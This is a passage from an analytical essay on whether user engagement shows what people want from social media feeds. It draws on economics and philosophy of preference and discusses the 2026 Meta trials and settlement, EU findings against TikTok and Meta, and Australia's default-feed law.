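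Even consistent choices can mislead an observer about what people want. In "Behaviour and the Concept of Preference" (1973), the economist Amartya Sen discussed two prisoners who would each get a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other did, though both would be better off if neither confessed than if both did. If a code of loyalty keeps both silent, an observer who infers preferences from behaviour will conclude that each man prefers the longer sentence. Similarly, someone may write "Congratulations!" under a colleague's post because it would be rude not to, but Facebook's 2018 formula still rewarded the post for the comment.

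In "Rational Fools" (1977), Sen objected that economists use one ranking to represent a person's interests, her welfare, her idea of what should be done and her actual choices, when these can all differ. If "what a user wants" just means what she chose, the claim that users want what they engage with is true by definition, and it doesn't show whether the feed is good for her. A company that means more than that needs evidence besides her choices.

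Zuckerberg's basic assumption is that people use a product more when it becomes more valuable to them, but this doesn't imply that every increase in use reflects an increase in value. Suppose engineers test 50 changes to a feed, and all 50 increase use. If 30 make the feed more valuable and 20 only make it harder to put down, the assumption holds, because every valuable change led to more use. Yet 40 percent of the changes did nothing for users. To infer value from use, Zuckerberg would also have to assume that little except value makes people use a product more.

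*Meta's Mark Zuckerberg Faces Jury in High-Stakes Civil Trial in Los Angeles* (Bansal, 2026) reports that the plaintiff's lawyer, Mark Lanier, asked Zuckerberg whether people tend to use something more if it is addictive. Zuckerberg said this can be true but doesn't apply in this case. Anyone who makes that claim has to explain why it doesn't apply, using evidence other than usage figures. Mosseri's testimony makes that harder. He said that he and his colleagues use the term "problematic use" for people who spend more time on Instagram than they feel good about, "and that definitely happens".

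In "An Economic Theory of Self-Control" (1981), Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin compared a person to a firm. A far-sighted planner resembles the owner, and a series of doers resemble the staff. Each doer exists for one short period and cares only about that period. The planner can change what the doers want to do, for instance through guilt, or limit what they can do, for instance by joining a savings club that holds the money until Christmas. The model explains why someone would pay for a commitment device such as a lock on her phone.

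A company that counts clicks gets evidence of what the late scroller's doers want several hundred times a night, but hardly any of what her planner wants. The doers' pleasure still matters, though. In Thaler and Shefrin's model, the planner gets her satisfaction from what the doers consume, so she weighs a good laugh at eleven o'clock against a tired morning. Kleinberg and colleagues count only what system 2 values, so the two models can disagree about how good the same evening was.

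Engagement is often good evidence of what someone wants. If she searches for how to fix a tap and watches the whole video, few people would doubt that she wanted to see it. But the claim that users want what they engage with is false as a general rule, because engagement shows that something moved her to act at that moment, and only sometimes that she would want it to.

### Whether giving people what they want avoids a value judgement

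Defenders of the claim could stop talking about wants and argue only that a service should respect people's choices. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, give the most careful version of this position. They defer to a person's choices because she made them, without trying to work out what she really wants, and they propose a rule that never overrules those choices. Roughly, option x is better for her than option y if she never chooses y when x is available.

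They also distinguish the options from what they call ancillary conditions. These are features of the situation that may sway a choice but don't matter to someone evaluating the result, such as the order of the options, the default, and when the person chooses. Suppose the late scroller can have one of three feeds tonight, and her choices depend on when someone asks her.

| When she chooses | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
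|---|---|---|---|
| At breakfast | Calm posts | The bus-lane argument | Arguments about a city she has never visited |
| At midnight | The bus-lane argument | Calm posts | Arguments about a city she has never visited |

The user never picks the arguments about the unfamiliar city when she could have the calm posts or the bus lane feed, so Bernheim and Rangel's rule ranks them last. She picks the calm posts over the bus lane feed at breakfast but the bus lane feed over the calm posts at midnight, so the rule doesn't rank those two. A designer who follows the rule can correct bad predictions without making a value judgement about her wants, but the rule gives no guidance when her wants conflict.

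If a user chooses one thing in advance and another in the moment, a designer has to disregard one of those choices to decide what she wants. Bernheim and Rangel note that some would trust the advance choice, because temptation hasn't yet affected it. Others would trust the choice in the moment, because they think she properly appreciates the reward only then and overthinks it from a distance. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that "choice patterns alone cannot resolve that controversy". Their framework lets an analyst exclude choices a person made while confused or manipulated, which might include a click on a misleading headline. But the analyst then has to justify a definition of manipulation.

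Bernheim and Rangel show that counting who made a choice, and when, as part of the option doesn't help anyone who chooses on another person's behalf. A defender of the claim might count the time this way and answer that a user's choices don't conflict, because a midnight argument chosen at midnight is a different option from a midnight argument chosen at breakfast, and she gets what she wants each time. But a designer who sets the weights in a ranking is choosing for her. If the option includes who chose it and when, she never had the chance to choose the feed that the designer picks, and the designer can learn nothing about it from her own choices.

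The third premise therefore fails wherever the available metrics favour different wants of the same person. A designer can't follow the instruction "give users what they want" for the late scroller just by measuring more accurately, because it doesn't specify whether to serve the wish to argue or the wish to be left in peace.

The companies don't consistently give users what they engage with. Clegg writes that doctors' advice to eat vegetables will never be as engaging as celebrity gossip, so Facebook placed information about Covid and voting at the top of people's feeds. That may well have been right, but Facebook was judging what people ought to see. Clegg also acknowledges that "Facebook's decision makers" set the parameters of the algorithms. In his analogy, the user buys the pasta and tomatoes, but Facebook still decides what to make for dinner.

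A company may choose watch time to earn advertising revenue, with no opinion about what is good for users. It then can't defend the choice by claiming that users want what they engage with, because any benefit to them is a side effect.

### If there is no true self to serve

Many behavioural economists treat a person's inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to work out what she would have chosen with full attention, complete information and perfect self-control. The objections so far might suggest that a designer should do the same for the late scroller. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object that this approach pictures a human being as a perfectly rational agent inside a psychological shell. Economists simply assume that this inner agent exists, though psychologists can study the shell around it.

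Two experiments illustrate that when people's choices are inconsistent, the inconsistency alone doesn't show which choice was the mistake. In one, students who had just received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to give it up, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. The gap seems irrational, but it doesn't show whether the first figure is too high or the second too low. In the other, workers chose free snacks, such as an apple or a Mars bar, for a day in the following week. They picked unhealthy snacks more often if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were presumably hungrier, than if they chose after lunch. This pattern doesn't show whether the healthy or the unhealthy choice was the mistake.

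Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are clearly mistakes. If several suppliers sell identical electricity and someone picks a more expensive one because the tariffs are confusing, we can call that a mistake because everyone would rather pay less for the same thing. There is no such agreed standard for choosing between two feeds, so that choice is more like the one between snacks.

The argument is a serious problem for critics who say that the late scroller's real preference is to sleep and that everything else is error, because they have chosen one of her conflicting preferences and presented their choice as a discovery. Daniel Hausman, a philosopher who has supported preference purification, disputes the argument in *On the Econ within* (2016). He questions both the claim that purified preferences have no psychological basis and the claim that we have little evidence about them.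 Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden acknowledge in their reply, *'On the Econ within'* (2016), that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they attack.

Whoever is right, the argument doesn't help the defence. If a user has no settled ranking behind her choices, her clicks don't reveal one, and the second premise is even weaker. Infante and colleagues retell an example from Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler in which cafeteria customers tend to take whatever food is displayed most prominently. The director can't just give them what they would choose on their own, because what they choose depends on how she arranges the counter. The top of a feed works in much the same way. When people click on the first post partly because it comes first, the company can't cite the clicks as an independent reason for putting it there.

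A user's preferences can conflict even if she has no inner agent with one true set of preferences. The user who scrolls late at night wants both to argue and to have a calm evening. Both are ordinary wants that she acts on at different times, and a designer can see that they clash without deciding which one reflects her true self.

### Borrowed and snobbish ideals

People may also say they want calm posts and documentaries because such answers sound respectable. If so, a company that follows those answers will give people what newspapers or their parents taught them to approve of, which isn't necessarily what they want.

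People sometimes back their ideals with money or effort. More than half of the people with limits in Allcott and colleagues' experiment would have given up some money to keep them, and a person who only wanted to sound virtuous could have done that for free. People can also learn an ideal from others and make it their own, as most of us did with keeping promises. Impulses have outside sources too, since people laugh at what their friends laugh at and join arguments that others started.

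But the objection is right about some important cases. In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck helps Jim to escape from slavery, then decides that he ought to hand him over. He can't do it, and he blames himself for his weakness. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett used the story in 1974 to show that sympathy can be a better guide than conscience. Huck's impulse was better than his considered view, which came from a slave-owning society.

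Similarly, someone who grew up in a community that condemns homosexuality may sincerely say that he doesn't want to see videos by gay couples in his feed, yet watch every one to the end. If the service stopped showing them, he might lose the only place where he sees people like himself. His viewing could be better evidence of what is good for him than anything he would say when asked. A designer who knows only that what a user says conflicts with what he does can't tell whether he is like this man or like the late scroller.

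### Paternalism

Overriding adults' behaviour for their own good is paternalistic, and Meta has used this objection in its defence. When experts Meta had hired confirmed that Instagram's beauty filters contributed to body-image problems among girls, Zuckerberg kept the filters. WYSU reports that he called removing them "paternalistic", and Quartz reports that he called an outright ban "overbearing". On the stand he described a compromise in which people could use the filters but Instagram wouldn't recommend them.

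The same compromise answers much of the objection as it applies to ranking. Ranking affects what a service promotes, and usually doesn't block anything. If the designer ranks the bus-lane argument lower, the late scroller can still look for it. She loses only the service's help in finding it, and at breakfast she may have wanted that help to stop.

A user might ask at breakfast for no arguments after ten at night, then want to see one at midnight. Hiding it goes against what she wants at that moment to serve something else she wants, while showing it goes against her earlier request. The service overrides one of her wants in either case, so the objection to overriding her doesn't by itself favour engagement. A defender could say that the most recent want should have priority. That view is respectable, but it is a value judgement, and the defence was supposed to avoid making one.

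The objection still applies to a designer who guesses what people want on reflection, or substitutes her own taste. Infante and colleagues mention a parent who limits how much chocolate a two-year-old eats. The child really does want the chocolate, and the parent overrules that desire because she is responsible for the child. A designer who decides that adults should watch science instead of gossip overrules them in the same way without being responsible for them. The objection is much weaker for young children, since adults overrule them every day, and this is one reason arguments about minors don't transfer directly to adults.

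### Whether unhappy users would leave

A general remark about addiction doesn't adequately answer Zuckerberg's question about why people would keep using a product they didn't like. People do abandon services, and companies watch for it. Jonathan Stray, who co-wrote the 2024 workshop report on ranking signals, told Tech Policy Press that ranking by engagement is good for long-term retention and isn't universally bad for users. Good retention would be surprising if engagement-based feeds made most people miserable.

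A user's decision to stay on an app shows only that she prefers the app as it is to the best alternative available to her. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a visit to the moreish feed was worth a fifth as much to the user as a visit to the original feed, and she kept coming. Because she can leave, the feed can't stay worse than her best alternative for long. But she may stay with any feed that is better than that alternative, even one that serves the wrong one of her conflicting preferences every night.

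Even that minimum is unreliable for people who underestimate their lapses or whose friends are all on one app. Zuckerberg said that people who don't feel safe eventually "go and join another community", but a person tired of being drawn into arguments gains little by moving to another service that also ranks by replies.

Companies may also respond to other pressures before they respond to dissatisfaction. Mosseri testified that he could hardly imagine a case in which putting safety first would be bad for revenue. But ETV Bharat's *Instagram Chief Takes Stand In A Trial Pitting Meta Against States* (2026) reports on testimony at another trial, in which four American states accuse Meta of harming children. George Volichenko, a former Meta data scientist, said his team wanted to turn on Instagram's "Take a Break" reminders by default for younger teenagers but didn't get approval. "The tradeoff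 to core metrics was not desirable," he said, referring to the metrics for how long and how often people use the products. His account suggests that a team judged on quarterly usage may never get to test Mosseri's claim about the long run. It doesn't contradict that claim, because nobody measured what the reminders would have done to revenue over several years.

### Four conclusions to keep apart

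Critics of engagement metrics often fail to separate four conclusions: that choosing a metric is a value judgement, that saying users want what they engage with hides this judgement, that companies have judged wrongly, and that what users prefer on reflection should always take priority. The arguments support some of these conclusions much more strongly than others.

When a user's wants conflict and the available metrics favour different ones, choosing a metric is a value judgement. This is true even if people engage freely, clicks are excellent evidence of what they want, and the company means well. The argument doesn't assume that users have a true inner self. But the choice can be technical when a user's wants agree, as with a contented music fan whose listening, stated preferences and later opinions all match.

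The defence "we give users what they want" hides this judgement, because listeners can't tell which want the speaker means. California Insider's *Meta Chief Zuckerberg Testifies in High-Stakes Social Media Addiction Trial* reports that Zuckerberg described a shift from time spent to "creating value", but that phrase doesn't identify a preference either until the company states how it measures value. According to Quartz, the plaintiff's lawyers pointed to internal milestones for raising average daily use beyond 40 minutes per user, and Zuckerberg replied that he wasn't trying to maximise time spent in a given month. Kelly Stonelake, a former employee who is suing Meta for sex discrimination, told Bansal that the company often framed its growth goals internally as engagement, opens per day and time spent.

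None of this proves that anyone intended to deceive. Clegg wrote plainly that people at Facebook set the parameters. Zuckerberg conceded in a deposition recorded in 2025 that time spent had been one of the company's major engagement goals until about 2017. Lee (2026), in *'That's not what we're trying to do'*, reports that jurors in New Mexico watched the deposition the following March. Someone who sincerely believes that use measures value may never notice that there was a choice to make.

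Showing that a company chose the wrong metric for a particular service takes further evidence as well as the philosophical argument. A designer could admit that watch time favours tonight's enjoyment over tomorrow's rest, and decide that this is fine for a comedy app. To show that she is mistaken, a critic would need to know how many users have the conflict, how much it harms them, and whether another ranking would do better. The Twitter audit provided some of this evidence for political posts, and the estimates from Allcott and colleagues suggest that overuse is common but does the average person fairly little harm.

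The claim that reflective preference should always take priority is probably false. Huck Finn is one counterexample, and the man who watches the forbidden videos is another. In 1975 the philosopher Gary Watson asked why a desire about one's desires should have special authority, since it is only another desire and a person might be conflicted about it too. Someone who plans every evening and never lets herself enjoy one might be better off if she followed her impulses more often.

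One can defend the weaker claim that a considered wish deserves extra weight if the person still holds it after several weeks and has given something up for it, especially if it mainly concerns her own life. The late scroller's wish to sleep would qualify if she had paid for a limit on her phone use and kept it for several weeks. Saying in a pop-up survey that she would like more documentaries would not be enough.

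### Chronological feeds and metrics that users choose

A company might hope to avoid judging which of a user's conflicting preferences to reward by not ranking for engagement. A chronological feed has an advantage for someone whose wants conflict, because it doesn't use her lapses to choose what to show her. If she joins an argument about bus lanes tonight, that won't cause the feed to show her more arguments tomorrow.

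Chronological order is also a ranking. It scores posts only by how recent they are, which favours whoever posts most. Suppose a user follows 70 friends who each post once a week and 10 publishers who each post nine times a day. Friends make up seven eighths of the accounts she follows, but they write only 10 of the 100 posts she could see each day. If the publishers double their output, her friends' share falls to about 5 percent. A designer who picks this order puts her wishes for news and for a feed she can understand ahead of her wish to hear from friends. Moehring and colleagues call the choice between today's default feeds and chronological ones a false choice, since there are many other ways to rank.

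Letting users pick the metric is more promising. A user could choose among "posts my friends discuss", "posts people were glad they saw" and "newest first", and the company would no longer have to guess which of her wants matters more. Clegg favours something like this. He writes that people should be able to adjust their personal algorithm "in the cold light of day", using breathing spaces that the platform builds into its design. Although he defends Facebook, his proposal implies that what people do in the heat of the moment isn't all they want.

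When a user chooses which metric to apply, the timing of her choice matters. The designer has to decide whether she can undo at midnight a choice she made at breakfast, and the same decision arises when users make requests in plain language. The designer's judgement therefore moves from the weights to the rules for changing them. The company also decides which metrics the user can choose from.

Few people open such menus. For example, Instagram introduced "Take a Break" as an option in 2021. NPR's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026) reports that at one point only 1.8 percent of teenagers used it, and that Instagram turned it on by default for teen accounts in late 2024. Arturo Béjar, who once led Facebook's Protect and Care team, testified that an optional safety setting is like an airbag you have to switch on every time you get into the car (Myrow, *The first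 week of testimony wraps in the federal child safety case*, 2026).

Low use might instead mean that teenagers didn't want the reminders. When Instagram launched the feature, Mosseri wrote that more than 90 percent of the people who used it kept it on, but they had chosen it themselves, so we can't infer from them what everyone else wants. A company could learn more by turning the reminders on for a random group and, some weeks later, asking those who kept them whether they are glad to have them. It would need to ask because many people keep a default whether or not they like it.

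A menu of metrics would have the same problem. Services should offer one, because people who use it gain a say over which of their wants the feed serves. But the designer still has to choose a default for everyone else, and can't justify that choice by pointing out that those users never changed it.

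## Who decides which preference counts, and what regulators now require

So far, the company that runs a feed has usually chosen the default, which most users will never change. Users, parents, courts, regulators or panels of ordinary people could make some or all of that choice instead. In 2026 governments began to claim a role in it. The European Commission objected to the weight TikTok gives to viewing time, Meta settled with most American states, and Australia passed a law on default feeds.

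### The company

Only a company's own staff can see every signal, test a new weight on a random group of users, and reverse most mistakes within days. No legislature could have worked out how many likes an angry reaction should count for on Facebook in 2018, or noticed two years later that the weight should be zero. A company also loses users if it misjudges their preferences badly enough.

But a company that sells advertising earns more when people stay longer, so it has a financial interest in the late scroller staying up. If it shortens her session by ten minutes and she spends them on a competitor's feed, it loses revenue and she still goes to bed just as late. A rule that binds every company removes this problem, which is one of the better arguments for regulation.

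### Users, through their settings

The user lives with the results and knows what she came for, so she is the obvious person to choose which preference counts. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's main law on online platforms, gives her some control over that choice. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their rankings and, if they offer several rankings, to make it easy to switch. Article 38 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer a version of each recommender without profiling, which means using her personal data to predict her interests.

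Regulators complained that platforms hadn't made opting out simple enough, according to Khaleej Times' *Australia proposes to let users switch off social media algorithms* (2026). The alternative feed can also be unattractive. When TikTok announced its alternative in 2023, Social Media Today reported that the For You feed would show videos popular in the user's area and around the world. Someone who wants fewer quarrels and more repair guides has little reason to choose that feed.

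As with optional timers, if few people chose such a feed, that wouldn't show that everyone else is content with recommendations based on what they watch. Some may want recommendations based on what they ask for, which neither feed provides.

The Australian government plans to require platforms to notify new and existing users and offer them a choice of default feed, with or without personal recommendations, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *My feed, My Way* (2026). Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care law on November 25, 2026, and it takes effect after 12 months. Companies that break it risk a penalty of up to 5 percent of global turnover or 109.2 million Australian dollars, whichever is greater, according to Khaama Press' *Australia Passes Digital Duty of Care Law for Tech Giants*.

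GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) explains that users will be able to set their feed to start with posts from accounts they follow every time they sign in. A choice that the late scroller makes at breakfast can therefore still apply at midnight. But the law doesn't make the unranked feed the default. The Straits Times' *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* reports that most experts would have preferred that default but expected it to provoke a fierce backlash from the companies.

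The choice of default can affect how many people get a feed they don't want. In YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, 46 percent of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26 percent preferred algorithmic ones. If only a tenth of people who disliked a default ever changed it, an algorithmic default would leave 41 out of 100 Americans with a feed they didn't want, and a chronological default would leave 23. Requiring everyone to choose could leave almost no one with a feed they didn't want.

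The heaviest users, by contrast, prefer algorithmic feeds to chronological ones by 44 percent to 38 percent. On the same assumption, the algorithmic default leaves 34 out of 100 of them with the wrong feed, and the chronological default leaves 40. A regulator who counts hours of use may therefore favour a different default from one who counts people. The poll can't show whether heavy users prefer the algorithm because it serves them well or because they are used to it.

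Mosseri, the head of Instagram, argues that people are worse off without ranking. He told an Australian press briefing that on a chronological feed, engagement can fall by as much as half, satisfaction scores drop sharply, and brands and publishers crowd out everyone else. Constantin (2026), in *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*, replies that the Australian bill is meant to lower engagement, and that professional accounts post so often because the ranked feed rewarded them for it.

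That deals with the fall in engagement but not the fall in satisfaction, which would be real evidence for ranking. To weigh that evidence, outsiders would need to know what Instagram asked, when it asked, and whether the people who answered had chosen the chronological feed or the company had assigned them to it. This last detail matters because Australians who use the new law will have chosen that feed.

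Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said of the plan, "If people want to doomscroll… that's up to them." The plan follows whichever preference a user expresses when the prompt appears, but it only lets her choose between the company's ranking and no personal recommendations. A user who wants recommendations ranked by what she is later glad to have seen can get them only if the company decides to build them.

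### Courts and the Meta settlement

Courts can make a company's staff testify and hand over documents, which is how the public learned about some of Meta's internal usage goals. In March 2026, the Los Angeles jury that had heard Zuckerberg and Mosseri testify found against Meta and YouTube. A verdict like this makes it costly for a company to harm users, but the jury decides whether the company is liable to a particular plaintiff, not how much a comment should count in a ranking score. The company's own staff decide what to change in response, and appeals can leave the case unresolved for years.

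A settlement can be more specific. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve claims by American states over harm to young people, and to change its products. Instagram's help page describes an agreement with 52 attorneys general, some of them from U.S. territories. The terms below come from *Australia targets social media algorithms in its crackdown on Big Tech* (Business Standard, 2026) and *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens* (Hutchinson, 2026).

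| Effect | Terms for young users in the United States |
|---|---|
| Limits use | Meta must restrict how long they can scroll, and they need a parent's consent to switch off certain safety settings |
| Adds a choice | From December 2026, teenagers can choose a feed of posts from accounts they follow, in chronological order |
| Changes what the ranked feed rewards | None of these terms |

The limit on scrolling helps a teenager who wants to stop and can't, but it does less for one who spends the permitted time on arguments she would rather avoid. The limit might affect the ranking indirectly, because an item that keeps a teenager scrolling is worth less to Meta once she is near her limit. But Meta could also respond by making the permitted minutes more gripping.

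The choice of feed has a similar gap, because teenagers who pick the chronological feed can still open the ranked one. The settlement's first measures do not change the ranked feed's signals or weights. Instagram says more protections will follow in 2027.

Eunews, a news site that covers the EU, reported in September that European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier had said the EU wouldn't accept an agreement with "just one or two safety measures", because European law targets addictive features such as infinite scrolling and autoplay. His criticism is fair, since the settlement changes little about the product, but removing autoplay doesn't change what a ranking rewards either.

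### Parents

Parents can see things that a company can't, such as whether a child is too tired for school, and they are responsible for the child's welfare. The settlement lets parents who supervise a teenager's Instagram account make the chronological feed the default. Because the parent chooses in advance and isn't tempted by the next clip, the choice may be closer to what the teenager would want on reflection.

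A parent's preference for a child may differ from the child's own, and a teenager may value recommended videos for reasons they wouldn't tell their parents. For example, a gay boy in a community that condemns homosexuality could lose access to videos by other gay people. Instagram's new setting still lets him open the ranked feed, which makes the setting less harmful to him but also less effective for a child who can't stop scrolling.

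Parental controls also depend on parents having the time and knowledge to use them, a problem the Commission raised when it examined TikTok. The controls do not help adults, whose wants conflict just as often.

Governments have begun to overrule both parents and children with age limits. Australia has barred children under 16 from several social networks since December 2025, but The Straits Times' *Australia says it won’t let big tech have ‘unfettered’ access to kids* reports that data from Qustodio, a parental-controls company, showed under-16s using apps such as Instagram and TikTok more. An age limit is meant to keep younger children from having a feed at all, so it doesn't settle which preference a feed should serve when a child reaches the limit or gets around it.

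### What the Digital Services Act requires

The DSA doesn't specify which metric a platform must use. Article 34 requires very large platforms to assess, at least once a year, the systemic risks of their services, including serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being, and to consider how their recommender systems affect those risks. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures, which can include changing a recommender. Under Article 28, platforms that children can use must give them a high level of privacy, safety and security.

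These duties concern harm, not conflicting preferences. A ranking that shows millions of people clips they slightly regret watching may serve the wrong preference without posing a systemic risk. The Commission could also object to a feed that a user sincerely wants if the feed seriously endangers her health.

A case begins with an investigation, which may lead to a preliminary finding. The company can then examine the Commission's file and reply in writing, or offer commitments to change. The Commission also consults a board of national regulators before it makes a final decision, which can carry a fine of up to 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover. It reached four preliminary findings about feeds and young users' safety on TikTok and Meta's services in 2026:

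| Date | Company | What the Commission objects to |
|---|---|---|
| February 6 | TikTok | Addictive design |
| July | Meta | Addictive design of Facebook and Instagram |
| July | TikTok | Weak protection of minors' accounts |
| November 6 | TikTok | A ranking that leads people into "rabbit holes" |

The July finding against TikTok concerns settings that let strangers see minors' profiles and videos, according to The Brussels Times' *TikTok accused of failing minors, faces penalties under EU crackdown*. It has little to do with metrics.

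### The findings on addictive design

In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily objected to TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. It said constant new content can put users on "autopilot" (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026), which is close to Kleinberg and colleagues' account of system 1. TikTok has time limits and parental controls, but the Commission considers the time limits too easy to dismiss. It suggests that TikTok disable infinite scroll over time, add effective breaks, including at night, and change its recommender system.

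The Commission also says TikTok ignored signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors use the app at night. Regnier said that 7 percent of children aged 12 to 15 spend four to five hours a day on the app, and that it is by far the platform teenagers use most after midnight, according to The Jakarta Post's *EU tells TikTok to change addictive design* (2026). These figures are a good reason to ask whether children have lost control, but heavy use doesn't prove that they have. Ahmed and colleagues found more regret after late-night sessions, though their sample was small and mostly undergraduate.

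TikTok called the Commission's description of its platform categorically false and said it would challenge the findings. Some lawyers doubt that the DSA supports the findings. The law firm Slaughter and May asks what the Commission must prove before it can force a redesign that might destroy much of a platform's value to creators and advertisers. The words "addictive design" don't appear in Article 34 or 35, though the law's recitals, which explain its purpose but don't impose duties, mention addictive behaviour.

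The Commission can answer that Article 34 covers serious harm to well-being, whatever causes it. *TikTok under the DSA* (2026), an analysis of the case, also reads Article 34 as covering risks from a platform's design as well as from individual posts. If that reading is right, the case depends mainly on whether the features cause enough harm and whether TikTok's remedies work.

The Commission reached a similar preliminary view of Instagram and Facebook in July. In September, 52 members of the European Parliament asked it to move faster, noting that the American states had already won safeguards. Regnier answered that Meta could still offer commitments but had proposed nothing good enough to close the case.

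### The finding on TikTok's ranking

The November finding addresses the choice of metric more directly than the others. According to The Straits Times' *EU tells TikTok to change ‘harmful’ For You feed*, a senior EU official said that the February case had focused on features such as notifications, while the new one was about the algorithm itself. The official acknowledged that the EU was targeting a business model based on engagement.

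The European Commission defines the problem in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* as endless, repeated exposure to content about subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image. According to the technology-law society SCL, the Commission reasons that TikTok's algorithm treats watching or liking a video as a sign of interest. If a user repeatedly watches videos about weight loss, the algorithm recommends more, which can increase anxiety or worsen an existing eating disorder. The Commission's preliminary view is that TikTok neither assessed this risk adequately nor did enough to reduce it.

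TikTok tries to vary its recommendations and offers a "not interested" button. The Commission says the variety doesn't do enough to reduce how often people see similar videos. It also says the button may not change the feed, because the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to a user's explicit choice to see less of something.

UNN's *The EU has brought serious accusations against TikTok*, citing The Guardian, reports that officials said TikTok kept recommending videos about diets and body image after a user tapped the button on a video about eating habits. Refreshing the feed interrupted these recommendations only briefly. Clubic's *C’est quoi ces « rabbit holes » dans lesquels TikTok enferme ses utilisateurs* points out that people can also reset the feed completely, but TikTok then starts learning from their viewing again. Clubic adds that the Commission's findings don't discuss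 this option.

TikTok's weights aren't public, but some invented ones show how viewing time can outweigh a request. Suppose a service gives each video 0.01 points per predicted second of viewing and subtracts 0.2 if the user has tapped "not interested" on that topic. If a user has done this for diet videos, one that she is likely to watch for 60 seconds scores 0.40. A cookery video that she would watch for 30 seconds scores 0.30, so the diet video still ranks first. The cookery video ranks first only if the penalty exceeds 0.30. If she keeps watching the diet videos she is shown, the service will predict longer viewing, and the penalty will have to be larger.

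The Commission suggests that TikTok rely more on explicit preferences, stop using viewing time as a signal, make its controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly. Removing viewing time alone wouldn't be enough. If the service with the four posts dropped viewing time from its ranking score and kept a weight of 1 on replies, the gossip headline would come first with 0.51 points, the quarrel would come second with 0.38, and the friend's repair guide would fall from third place to last.

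But removing viewing time would make it easier to put the guide first by adding survey answers. The weight on the predicted chance that a user calls a post worth her time would have to exceed about 0.57, compared with 0.75 when viewing time also counts. The Commission's first two suggestions therefore work better together. The drawback of removing viewing time is that the service would learn less about people who watch contentedly and never tap anything.

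Explicit preferences can be harmful too. A person with an eating disorder may like diet videos, search for them and ask for more, and a feed that followed her requests could worsen her illness. Showing her fewer of these videos would protect her health, and it would also respect her choice if she had tapped "not interested", but it would override her choice if she had asked for more. A law about risks to well-being gives a regulator grounds to put her health first. A designer who adopts the Commission's suggestions still has to decide how to handle such requests.

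TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users "direct and intuitive control", according to Boston 25 News' *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*. TikTok could settle much of this dispute with an experiment. It could ask volunteers which topic they want to see less of, apply a "not interested" tap to that topic for a random half of them, and count how many similar videos each group sees over the following weeks. If the button works as well as the company says, the half with the tap should see far fewer.

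### The free-speech objection

Critics also object that power over feeds gives a government power over speech. Australia's opposition leader, Angus Taylor, said the Digital Duty of Care law gives the government excessive powers and could undermine freedom of expression. The American ambassador, David Brat, warned that large fines and vague definitions of harm could lead platforms to restrict lawful posts. Communications minister Anika Wells answered that the law is about platforms' conduct rather than people's speech, and that the government had removed a clause that would have let ministers define harmful content.

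Her answer works well for the choice of default feed, which applies equally to all opinions. It works less well for the duty to protect under-18s from content such as posts that glorify crime or encourage hostile attitudes towards women. A platform can't carry out that duty without judging what people say, and a cautious platform will remove too much.

The same distinction applies to the case against TikTok, which concerns lawful videos that may do harm only when someone sees dozens of them. A ban on using viewing time would apply equally to videos about grief and videos about football. But if the Commission then judges the new feed by how often it shows videos about sadness, TikTok will have a reason to suppress them, including those that help grieving people.

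In the United States, companies can argue that a ranking is their own speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a majority of the Supreme Court reasoned that a platform makes protected editorial choices when it ranks or removes posts under its own content standards. The majority left open whether this also holds for a feed that responds only to how users behave. A company that says its feed merely reflects what users do therefore weakens its claim that the ranking expresses its own judgement.

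### How much to leave to regulators

Regulators can demand internal documents and set rules for competing companies at the same time. They answer to elected governments, at least indirectly, while a company's ranking team answers to its managers. But regulators know less than the company about how its system works, and a government may be tempted to use its influence over feeds against its critics.

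Investigations are also slow. The Commission opened its TikTok investigation in February 2024 and took more than two and a half years to reach a preliminary view of the ranking. X changed its weights repeatedly in a shorter period.

Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, faults the DSA's procedure. Platforms write their own risk assessments, and regulators then have to prove that these fall short, without clear standards to measure them against. Dittmer, who draws on Amnesty International's research and campaign against TikTok, wants binding design standards that companies would have to prove they meet. The standards would include feeds that are based on users' expressly signalled preferences and are on by default, not "hidden away in user options".

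Shifting the burden of proof to companies makes sense because they hold the data. Prescribing which signals they reward is riskier. A rule that every feed must follow explicit preferences would help the late scroller, who knows she wants fewer quarrels, but it might leave someone who never states a preference with whatever is popular. A safer rule would require companies to publish which signals they reward and to test whether users are later glad of the result. It could also require them to give more weight to a user's explicit request to see less of something than to viewing time, which would meet the Commission's main objection without dictating the rest of the formula.

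### Panels of users

Even with such a rule, somebody would have to choose the default ranking for users who state no preference, and a panel of users could do it. Aviv Ovadya's *Towards Platform Democracy* (2021) proposed that platforms refer contentious policy questions to assemblies of people chosen by lot. A company or regulator could pay several hundred randomly selected users to spend a few weekends comparing feeds, hearing from the company's engineers and critics, and looking at evidence of what people later regretted. The panel could then recommend which preference the default should favour.

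Panel members wouldn't earn more if other people scrolled for longer, they would know what it is like to use the feed, and they would have more time to think than someone answering a pop-up. But whoever chose the evidence and the options could steer them, and people who can give up several weekends may differ from those who can't. Members might also recommend a feed of documentaries because it seems respectable, even though they would never watch it themselves. The organisers could reduce this risk by having members use each candidate feed for a month before they vote.

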